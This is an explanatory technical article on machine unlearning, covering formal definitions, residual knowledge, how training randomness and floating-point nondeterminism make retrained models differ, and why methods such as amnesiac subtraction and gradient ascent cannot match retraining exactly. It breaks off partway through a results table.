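# Residual knowledge after machine unlearning, and how randomness in training limits complete forgetting

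## What does it mean for a trained model to forget data?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that aims to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget data "completely and quickly". Retraining from scratch without the data removes its effect completely, but it is slow. Much of the research since then has gone into quicker methods, and people still disagree about how complete those are.

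The early motive for making models forget data was legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to erasure", lets people demand on certain grounds that an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Removing a record's influence from a model that has already learned from it is harder than deleting the record from a database. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on such cases. *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists possible remedies ranging from a fine to erasing the whole dataset or the model itself, subject to proportionality and to whether retraining is possible. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the same opinion,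 notes that regulators can order deletion on their own initiative, and that deletion may be technically complex for AI models.

There are now other reasons to make a model forget data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) mentions data that is copyrighted, unlawfully collected, or poisoned, meaning that someone planted it to corrupt the model. Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as information that would help somebody build a biological weapon, but this is a different kind of problem.

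### How training uses an example

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how training sets these weights. They start at random values. The training program then runs the model on a minibatch, a small random batch of perhaps 32 examples. It computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step with fresh minibatches, usually going through the whole dataset several times.

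The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write a single step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L(M_{w_t}(x_i),\, y_i)}{\partial w}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $b$ is the number of examples in the minibatch, and $L$ is the loss on example $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small constant that sets how far the weights move.

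Anna's contribution is spread through the sum because the program computes each correction at the current weights, $w_t$, which depend on every earlier step. If her photo is in the minibatch at step 10, it shifts the weights at that step, and every later correction comes out a little different, including corrections from photos of other people.

Training also involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes a run's pseudo-random choices, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

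### The target of unlearning

The full training data $D$ consists of a forget set $F$, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $R$, which holds the rest. The original model is trained on all of $D$, while a retrained model is trained from scratch on $R$ alone. An unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original model.

Retrained models serve as the standard because they are trained without $F$, but retraining is expensive. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that large generative models now train on trillions of tokens (word fragments), so retraining one for every deletion request is impractical.

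Two training runs on $R$ with different seeds produce two different retrained models, and neither is more correct than the other. The formal definitions of unlearning therefore compare procedures, by how likely each is to produce each possible model. One procedure retrains on $R$, and the other trains on $D$ and then unlearns $F$. Unlearning is exact when both procedures give the same probability distribution over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write this as $\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a probability distribution over models, $\Theta'$ is a random unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ is a random retrained one.

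Under this definition, an unlearned model need not have the same weights as any particular retrained model. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data may have different weights, and that models trained on different data may have the same weights.

Approximate unlearning asks only that the two mixtures be close. The usual yardstick comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one person's record can change the result of a computation. Write $M_u$ for a random unlearned model, $M_r$ for a random retrained model, and $S$ for any set of models, for instance all those that label Anna's photo correctly. The method achieves (ε, δ)-indistinguishability if, for every $S$,

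$$\Pr[M_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M_r \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[M_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M_u \in S] + \delta$$

In words, for any property a model might have, the chance that an unlearned model has it is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance that a retrained model has it, plus δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so that $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, and 40% of retrained models label Anna's photo correctly because they learned about faces from other people. By the first line, the share of unlearned models that label it correctly can be at most 0.40 × 1.105 + 0.01, or about 45%. By the second line, it must be at least (0.40 − 0.01) / 1.105, or about 35%. A model's answer for this photo therefore gives very little evidence about whether Anna's data was used in the original training.

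If no retrained model ever has some property, its probability is zero and multiplying by $e^{\varepsilon}$ still gives zero, so δ alone limits how often an unlearned model may have that property, here to one time in a hundred. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

Even a proven unlearning method guarantees little if ε is large. With ε = 3, the multiplier e^ε is about 20, so a property found in 4% of retrained models could appear in about 80% of unlearned ones.

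Some researchers reject the relaxation on principle. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that a forgotten example should have no influence on the model, whereas a bound of this kind allows a small influence. Others loosen the requirement further and compare only predictions. Their standard, retrain equivalence, requires an unlearned model to predict as a retrained model does. Yu and colleagues measure the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a set of test inputs, and count the standard as met when that distance falls below a chosen tolerance. This is easier to check than a statement about all possible models, but it compares only one unlearned model with one retrained model. The predictions of two models retrained with different seeds also differ, so if the tolerance is smaller than that difference, even a retrained model would fail the test.

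### Removing examples and removing knowledge

Suppose a newspaper withdraws an article that reported an election result, but the retain set contains hundreds of other articles about the same election. Every model retrained on that set will be able to name the winner, so a perfectly unlearned model will too. This satisfies the definition of unlearning, which concerns only what the withdrawn article added.

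Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy dataset of shapes, in which the forget set contains two circles and one star. A model retrained without them still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. Correct unlearning reproduces both results, so a method that also made the model misclassify the circles would be incorrect.

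The memorization score, which Feldman proposed in 2020, is a standard measure of how much a single example added to a model. It is the probability that a model predicts the example's label when trained with the example, minus the same probability when trained without it. An ordinary, correctly labelled photo of a cat tends to score near zero. A photo of a cat labelled "chair" scores near one, because hardly any model would predict "chair" for that photo unless the mistake had been in its training data.

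Removing a fact or an ability altogether is a different task from removing specific training examples. The few examples someone supplies only illustrate what to remove, and the target is a model trained without any example of that kind, including the ones nobody listed. Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this task and call the removal of specific examples "untraining". A couple of months later, Yoon and colleagues made much the same distinction but used "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of examples, and words like "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for the rest. The two tasks coincide only if the forget set already contains every example of the behaviour.

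Removing a topic from a model and removing the influence of specific training files are different tasks. It hardly matters which one is called "forgetting", but confusing them causes problems. To "forget Stephen King", in an example from Yoon and colleagues, could mean forgetting his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or film adaptations. Someone has to make a policy decision about what to include, while deleting a list of files requires no such decision. The confusion also makes evaluations misleading. Many tests count a model as having forgotten when it stops giving correct answers about the forget set. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a test, though no model retrained without the forget set would behave that way.

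The opposite error is also possible. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on someone else's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model might stop answering those problems but keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a model retrained without the solutions would also have the skill.

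### Residual knowledge

By the same comparison, residual knowledge is information from the forget set that an unlearned model contains beyond what retrained models contain. If the unlearned model can still recite the withdrawn article's third paragraph, that is probably residual knowledge, unless other sites had copied the article. Being able to name the election winner is not, because retrained models can do that too.

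Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, turn the excess into a number for image classifiers. They take a forget example $x$ with correct label $y$ and alter it very slightly, many times over, at random. The residual knowledge ratio is

$$r = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

where $x'$ is an altered copy, $m$ the unlearned model and $a$ a retrained one. If the unlearned model labels 60 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model 40, the ratio is 1.5. Hsu and colleagues worry about values above 1 and are more relaxed about values below it. Strictly speaking, a ratio well below 1 also misses the target, since the unlearned model then does worse on the forgotten example than a model that never trained on it. And because the formula uses one model of each kind, the choice of retrained model affects the answer.

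Two other probes are common. A membership inference test uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. A relearning test measures how quickly, or from how little data, an unlearned model regains what it was supposed to forget. Hsu and colleagues count the passes over the data needed to bring the loss on the forget set back to within 5% of the original model's. Neither result is very informative without a comparison to a retrained model. A retrained model can also learn the forget set quickly if the retain set contains similar material, so a relearning test has to show that the unlearned model learns it faster than the retrained one.

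### What "impossible" can mean

People sometimes say that exact removal is impossible when training is random. This can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Retraining a model without the forgotten data gives a different result for each random seed, so there is no single model that an unlearned model should match exactly.

Another claim is that an update that takes little compute may be unable, in general, to turn the original model into one that meets the target, even if the target is a whole range of models. Yu and colleagues argue this for methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, applied to models trained on several datasets in stages. Two such models may have trained on the same data in a different order, and the same update can't be relied on to make both behave as if retrained without the forget set. Radić and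 colleagues reach the related result that different datasets can produce the same trained model and yet require very different models once the same examples are removed, so a method that receives only the model and the forget set can't determine which model to produce. Neither argument depends on a random seed, which is a good reason to keep this claim separate from the one about the target.

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can prove from a finished model, or even from a log of its training, that certain data played no part, because other data could have led to the same weights. They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used. On their account, a company could retrain from scratch without the data and still be unable to prove it by handing over the model.

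## How much do two training runs on the same data differ?

Two models trained on the same data with different seeds usually reach almost the same overall accuracy, but their predictions differ on many individual examples. These differences matter more for unlearning than the small gap in accuracy, because deletion requests concern individual examples.

### Sources of randomness

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate. The program draws random starting weights and usually reshuffles the examples for each pass over the data. Image classifiers often train with augmentation, which randomly crops or mirrors each picture. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at every step. Setting the random seed fixes all of these choices, at least on one machine with one set of software.

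The arithmetic adds randomness that nobody chose. Computers store most of the numbers in training in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. In the 32-bit version, the numbers that the format can represent around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The order of a sum therefore changes its result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

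$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Training consists largely of long sums, such as the average of the corrections from a minibatch. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the pieces can vary from run to run. The effect on a single operation is normally tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one test.

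A fixed seed does not prevent this. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that runs of MiniGo, a program that learns to play Go, needed quite different amounts of training to reach the same quality even when the seed stayed the same. Most training software has a deterministic mode that forces a fixed order, but it slows training. In *Randomness In Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that this mode added between 1% and 111% to the GPU time of ten widely used networks. Their worst case was a test network with large filters on an older GPU, which took about seven and a half times as long.

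Deterministic mode also works only within one type of hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different generations of NVIDIA GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

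### Similar accuracy, different answers

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 models, varying only that source. Zhuang and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet, a much larger set, with five models per condition. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average.

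| Experiment | What varied between runs | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen | Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen | Only low-level GPU operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues | Only the choices a seed controls | 0.10 | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues | Only the tooling | 0.05 | 14.7% |

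In both experiments, rounding order alone produces nearly as much disagreement between runs as the choices that a seed controls. The effects are not additive, so fixing the seed while leaving the GPU in its normal mode removes very little of the disagreement.

In a much larger experiment, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one small classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan estimates that the spread would be only 0.033 points on fresh images of the same kind, so most of the measured spread came from using a limited set of test images. Results on some individual images varied much more between runs. One test image was classified correctly in 36% of the runs, and another in 61%.

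Overall accuracy stays so steady because the errors are nearly independent. A run that gets the first of those images right is no more likely than any other to get the second one right, so the lucky and unlucky outcomes average out over 10,000 test images. If errors were fully independent, the standard deviation of accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

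where $n$ is the number of test images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. For Jordan's runs the formula gives 0.145 points, against a measured 0.149.

These figures come from test images, which the models never trained on. They are a fair guide for unlearning because a retrained model has never trained on the forget set either. If Anna's photo behaved like Jordan's 36% image, a retrained model would label it correctly about one time in three. Someone who compared the unlearned model with a single retrained model would draw a different conclusion depending on whether that retrained model got the label right.

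Two runs should disagree more on harder tasks. If the runs are collectively well calibrated, two of them should disagree about as often as one is wrong. Suppose there are two categories, cat and dog, and consider all the images that a share $q$ of runs labels "cat". Two random runs disagree about such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. Good calibration means that a share $q$ of these images really are cats. A random run therefore mistakes a cat for a dog with probability $q(1-q)$ and a dog for a cat with the same probability, so it is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$ too. Jiang and colleagues proved the general result in 2021, and Jordan gives a simplified proof. It fits the CIFAR-10 models of Summers and Dinneen, which are wrong on 10% of images and disagree on 10.7%. It fits ImageNet less well, where the models of Zhuang and colleagues are wrong on about 23% and disagree on only 15%.

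Variation is also larger for unusual data. Zhuang and colleagues trained classifiers on photos of celebrities and found that accuracy on older people, who had few positive examples in the training data, varied up to 3.3 times as much between runs as overall accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 models on ImageNet and estimated that the spread in their accuracy was 0.257 percentage points on sketches, against 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Retrained models could therefore differ most on a forget set that contains most of the examples of some rare kind.

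### Variation between language models

Language models show a similar pattern, though there is less evidence because each run takes much more computation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each size. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, except in a few outlier runs.

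Training runs can differ more on a single benchmark than on an average over many. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly on several benchmarks across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run used the same data order. These models are small by current standards, and how much the largest ones vary is mostly unknown.

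*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The predictions of larger models diverged early in training and then slowly converged again, while those of smaller models never reconverged. Predictions were more similar for frequent words and function words like "the" than for rare words and content words. Names and personal details tend to be rare content words, so retrained language models probably differ most on the kind of text that people ask to have removed.

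### How a tiny difference grows

Since every correction depends on the current weights, a single rounding error is enough to set two runs on slightly different paths. For a single weight, the gap $\delta_t$ between the runs at step $t$ changes approximately as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta h)\,\delta_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves gently upwards like a bowl, $h$ is positive, the factor in brackets is below 1 and the gap shrinks. Where the loss curves downwards, $h$ is negative and the gap grows. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = -2$, the factor is 1.2, and a gap of 0.0000000005 becomes about 0.04 after 100 steps.

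Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight of a 14-layer network by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. The accuracies of the two runs differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but both runs ended at about 90%. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and found that the two finished models disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for models with entirely different seeds. In a network with only one layer, which has a bowl-shaped loss, Summers and Dinneen found that a minimal change to the starting weights stays small throughout training.

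The effect of a disturbance depends on when it happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks with identical random choices and disturbed one of each pair at a chosen moment. Afterwards, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checked whether the loss rose in between. A large rise, called a loss barrier, means the runs have settled on separate solutions. Disturbing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a barrier, but disturbances of the same size made after only 0.5% of training had much less effect. They also tested whether the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, but rearranging the neurons did not lower the barrier. The gap between the runs did not grow exponentially over training, so the formula above explains why small differences can grow but does not predict how fast.

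Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite about timing. When they trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies still varied almost as much as usual. But they let the randomness continue for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single small change. A network may well recover from one late change but still end up different after thousands of them.

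Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, is usually more stable than training from random weights, although Kwok and colleagues found that longer earlier training made it less stable on some language tasks. Its results can still vary a lot between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a standard deviation in accuracy of more than 4 percentage points (a variance of 18.22) across five seeds on its least stable task.

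### Why reusing the seed does not help

Training again with the same seed but without Anna's photo does not give the particular model that the original run would have produced if the photo had never been there. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but how those numbers affect training depends on how many examples there are.

Deleting one training example can change every minibatch, including those that came before it, even if the seed stays the same. A simple shuffle can pick each example by dividing a random number by the number of examples left and using the remainder as a position, counting from zero. With six examples, A to F, and a seed that gives the random numbers 23, 17, 40, 11 and 8, the first pick is F, because 23 divided by 6 leaves a remainder of 5. The full order is F, C, A, E, B, D, so with two examples to a minibatch the model trains on FC, then AE, then BD. If D is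 deleted, the first pick becomes E, because 23 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, and the minibatches become EB, CF and A.

Keeping the original order and closing the gap doesn't solve the problem either, since every later example moves up one place. For language models, Donaghy and colleagues join documents into one stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens, so deleting a document would shift the boundaries of every later window. Dropout and augmentation can also change for later examples, because they draw on random numbers that the missing example would have used.

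Jordan found that changing only the first minibatch produces about as much disagreement between runs as changing the whole seed. A model retrained with the old seed is therefore no better a guide to what would have happened without the deleted data than a model retrained with a new one.

### Replaying the run with the example masked

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) takes a more careful approach, repeating the original run step by step but replacing each forgotten example with a dummy example that has zero weight in the loss. Everything else stays the same, including the rest of each minibatch, the random numbers and the learning rate at each step. The program has to add up the losses in a minibatch instead of averaging them, because an average over fewer examples would give each remaining one more weight.

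This only works if the developer logged, during the original run, which examples went into each minibatch, in which order, and with which seed and learning rate. Abdullah X stores the settings in a 32-byte record per minibatch and keeps the list of examples separately. The developer also needs a copy of the model and the optimizer's state (the optimizer is the program that applies the corrections), saved from before the model trained on the first forgotten example, and arithmetic that gives the same result every time. A model trained in the usual way has no such record, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

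With those preparations, the replay can be exact. Abdullah X replayed a further round of training of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, with a random 5% of the examples removed. All 2.8 billion weights matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run that followed the same masking rule. On a smaller Pythia model, the replay was exact for four different deletion requests, but removing the examples and closing the gaps gave different weights every time. These tests ran on a single GPU with fixed software. For larger runs, Donaghy and colleagues built software that performs every sum in the same order on any supported hardware, and used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose individual steps anyone can replay and check. They designed it for auditing, but masked replay on many machines would need the same kind of arithmetic.

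Replay often saves little work compared with retraining from scratch, because it must repeat all training from the first forgotten example onward. If 400 forgotten examples are placed at random in a single pass over the data, the first comes on average about 0.25% (1/401) of the way through. If training makes several passes, even a single forgotten example appears in the first pass, so all the later passes must be repeated.

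Masked replay also requires choosing some conventions. If every example in a step is masked, Abdullah X skips the step. Taking it would still change the weights under some optimizers, which shrink them a little at every step whatever the data, and Abdullah X accepts that this would define a different but possible target. More importantly, the replay keeps the original run's seed, which was arbitrary. With another seed, the replay would have led to another model, which might have labeled Anna's photo differently. So the comparison target is still the whole distribution of retrained models, and a test of unlearning generally needs several models drawn from it.

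## Why can the effect of an example not simply be subtracted?

Training adds up many small corrections to the weights. Recording the corrections that came from Anna's photo and subtracting them all at the end would give the wrong weights, because the photo also changed the corrections that came from other examples. Subtraction would take only one step, whereas masked replay repeats every step from the photo's first appearance onward.

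A model with a single weight is enough to show the error. The weight $w$ starts at 0, the loss on an example $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.5. The slope of the loss is $w - x$, so each step moves $w$ halfway towards the current example. The forget example is $x^* = 4$ and the retained example is $x = 2$. Retraining takes one step, on the retained example alone, and moves $w$ from 0 to 1.

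| Order | $w$ after step 1 | $w$ after step 2 | Recorded update of $x^*$ | $w$ after subtraction | Retrained $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^*$ first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x^*$ last | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

When $x^*$ comes first, it moves $w$ to 2, the value the retained example pulls it toward, so the retained example makes no correction. Without $x^*$, the retained example would have made a correction of 1. Subtraction removes the update of $x^*$ but doesn't add this missing correction. When $x^*$ comes last, it affects no later corrections, so subtraction gives exactly the right weight.

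The true effect of $x^*$ in the first order is 1 rather than the recorded 2, because the later step halved it. Each later step multiplies the gap between the runs with and without $x^*$ by roughly $1 - \eta h$, the same factor by which rounding errors grow or shrink. Here that factor is 0.5. With ten later steps instead of one, the effect of $x^*$ would be about 0.002, and subtracting the recorded 2 would remove about a thousand times too much. Where the loss curves downwards, the gap grows and subtraction removes too little. Subtracting the right amount requires knowing the curvature at every later step, which depends on the later examples.

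### Amnesiac unlearning

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, turned subtraction into a practical method called amnesiac unlearning. The developer logs which examples were in each minibatch and saves the change that each minibatch made to the weights. When a deletion request arrives, the developer computes

$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{s \in B} \Delta_s$$

where $\theta$ is the original model's weights, $B$ is the list of minibatches that contained at least one forget example, and $\Delta_s$ is the saved change from minibatch $s$.

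Graves and colleagues point out that if a model trains on three minibatches and the developer then undoes the second update, the result differs from a model trained on only the first and third, because the third update would have been different without the second. They argue that the damage is small when few minibatches are involved.

A second source of error is that the method subtracts whole minibatches. If a minibatch holds 32 examples, removing Anna's photo also removes the contributions of 31 other examples in each pass over the data. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed 1% of the minibatches or less. It fell quickly when they removed more, but a little further training repaired it. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that larger minibatches worsen the damage to retained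 data.

Saving every update also takes a lot of storage. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, each update takes 4 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes. The log for masked replay is much smaller. Graves and colleagues reply that storage is usually cheaper than retraining.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a membership inference test identified 97% of the targeted training examples before unlearning with their method and none immediately afterwards. But their baseline was the original model after some further training without those examples, not a model retrained from scratch. Membership tests wrongly flag some examples that a model has never seen, so the test might have flagged some of the targeted examples in a retrained model.

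Another test gave a less clean result. The researchers removed every minibatch containing a handwritten 3 from a digit classifier, then used the model to generate images of what it associated with that label. The images were dark and jumbled, but the general shape of the digit was still faintly visible. After several more passes of training without any 3s, the images were almost unrecognisable.

In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) tested whether a good result on a membership test means that amnesiac unlearning has come close to retraining. They varied the training settings to produce 27 sets of models, each with an original, a retrained model, and one unlearned by subtraction. The correlation between the forgotten example's membership risk and the distance from the retrained weights was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so a lower risk did not mean closer weights.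 Distance between weights is also a flawed measure, because two networks can have their neurons in a different order and still give identical answers. Even so, the zero on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence of removal, and *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes the method as imperfect and without guarantees.

### The cost of a proper correction

Thudi and colleagues also worked out what subtraction leaves behind. They rewrote the whole of training in terms of gradients at the starting weights. For two steps, this gives

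$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the gradients of the loss on the first and second examples, and $H_1$ is the curvature of the loss on the second example, all measured at $w_0$. The middle term is a plain sum, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it. The last term is an interaction between the two examples, and it does depend on the order.

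In the one-weight case, the plain sum contributes 3 in either order. The interaction contributes −1 if $x^*$ comes first and −0.5 if it comes last, which gives the final weights of 2 and 2.5 in the table.

The developer can easily remove the part of the plain sum that comes from $x^*$, using only the starting weights and the example, without a log of updates. Thudi and colleagues call this single gradient unlearning. In the one-weight case, it subtracts 2 in both orders and leaves 0 and 0.5, but the right answer is 1.

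Removing the interactions takes the most computation. In a run of $t$ steps, an example that appears once is part of $t - 1$ of the largest interaction terms, one for each other step. Each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With one example per minibatch, calculating them all therefore takes about as much computation as training again, and with $b$ examples per minibatch it takes about $1/b$ as much. The full calculation would take more, because these estimates leave out the smaller interactions among three or more steps and the example's appearances in other passes over the data.

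For the error that remains if the developer ignores the interactions, they derive the estimate

$$e = \eta^2 \, \sigma \, \frac{t-1}{2}\, \lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert$$

where $\sigma$ is the average over training steps of the loss's sharpest curvature and $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert$ is how far the weights moved in training. The error would vanish if the loss had no curvature. For two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimate rose almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the longer a model trains, the worse this kind of subtraction gets.

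### Unlearning from the forget set alone

Most practical unlearning methods for language models train the finished model a little further to make it worse on the forget set, and use no log of updates. Yu and colleagues call such a method local if it needs only gradients computed on the forget set. Local methods are attractive because the compute they need doesn't grow with the retain set.

The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget examples. Here is what it does to the two one-weight models, with the same learning rate of 0.5:

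| Original model | Before unlearning | After 1 step | After 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^*$ came first | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| $x^*$ came last | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.625 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

One step takes the first model to the retrained weight of 1 but leaves the second at 1.75. Further steps can't bring both to 1, because each step widens the gap between them by half. A learning rate of 1 would have brought the second model to 1 in one step, but choosing the right rate for each model requires knowing something about how it was trained.

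Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Their standard is retrain equivalence, which requires the average squared distance $d$ between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models on $m$ test inputs to be at most a tolerance $\tau$.

The models in the proof have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and training order affects which one comes out. Training has two stages, one on dataset $A$ and one on dataset $B$. Each stage minimises a ridge regression loss,

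$$\lVert X\theta - y \rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the right answers, and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ the weights from the end of the previous stage. The second term keeps the weights from moving far from where they were. Training on $A$ and then $B$ gives $\theta_{AB}$, while the opposite order gives $\theta_{BA}$. If the data come from continuous distributions, the chance that the two are equal is zero.

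Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. With $k$ forget examples, inputs $X_U$ and answers $y_U$, each step multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix and then subtracts a fixed vector $c$:

$$\theta_t = (I + M)\,\theta_{t-1} - c, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U, \qquad c = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top y_U$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's cancels $c$, because both models unlearn the same examples. The difference $\Delta_t$ between their weights after $t$ steps is therefore

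$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0$$

At every step, the matrix $M$ enlarges the part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. In the one-weight case, the factor corresponding to $I + M$ is 1.5.

The theorem turns this into a claim about predictions. After some number of steps $t_0$,

$$d\left(\theta_{AB}^{(t)}, \theta_{BA}^{(t)}\right) \ge \frac{\sigma_U^2 \lVert P\Delta_0 \rVert^2}{4m}(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

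Here $P\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial difference in the directions of the forget inputs, $\rho$ is the average rate at which $M$ stretches it, and $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly changes in those directions affect predictions on the test inputs. All of these are positive, so the two models' predictions diverge exponentially. With $\rho = 0.5$, the lower bound grows more than 3,000-fold in ten steps. Two models that are both within $\tau$ of the same retrained model can be at most $4\tau$ apart, so once the bound passes $4\tau$, at least one of them has failed.

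Whether models with different training histories share a target depends on what is deleted. If the forget set is all of $B$, they share one, because retraining uses only $A$. If parts of both datasets remain, retraining in the original order would give each model its own target. But the distance between those two targets is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so one of the models eventually fails to match its target.

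A bigger weakness is that the bound on predictions applies only after $t_0$ steps, which may be a long time. Gradient ascent eventually ruins a linear model anyway, which is why people stop early. The proof also covers only gradient ascent. For other local methods, and for real language models, the evidence comes from experiments.

### Four orders of the same four datasets

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They made four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. The four versions of each model therefore have the same retraining target.

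They applied three local methods to every version. One was gradient ascent. Another was negative preference optimization (NPO), which pushes less hard as the unwanted answers become rare compared with the model's starting point. The third, SimNPO, is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the starting model for comparison. The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of the standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the scores after one pass of unlearning were:

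| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
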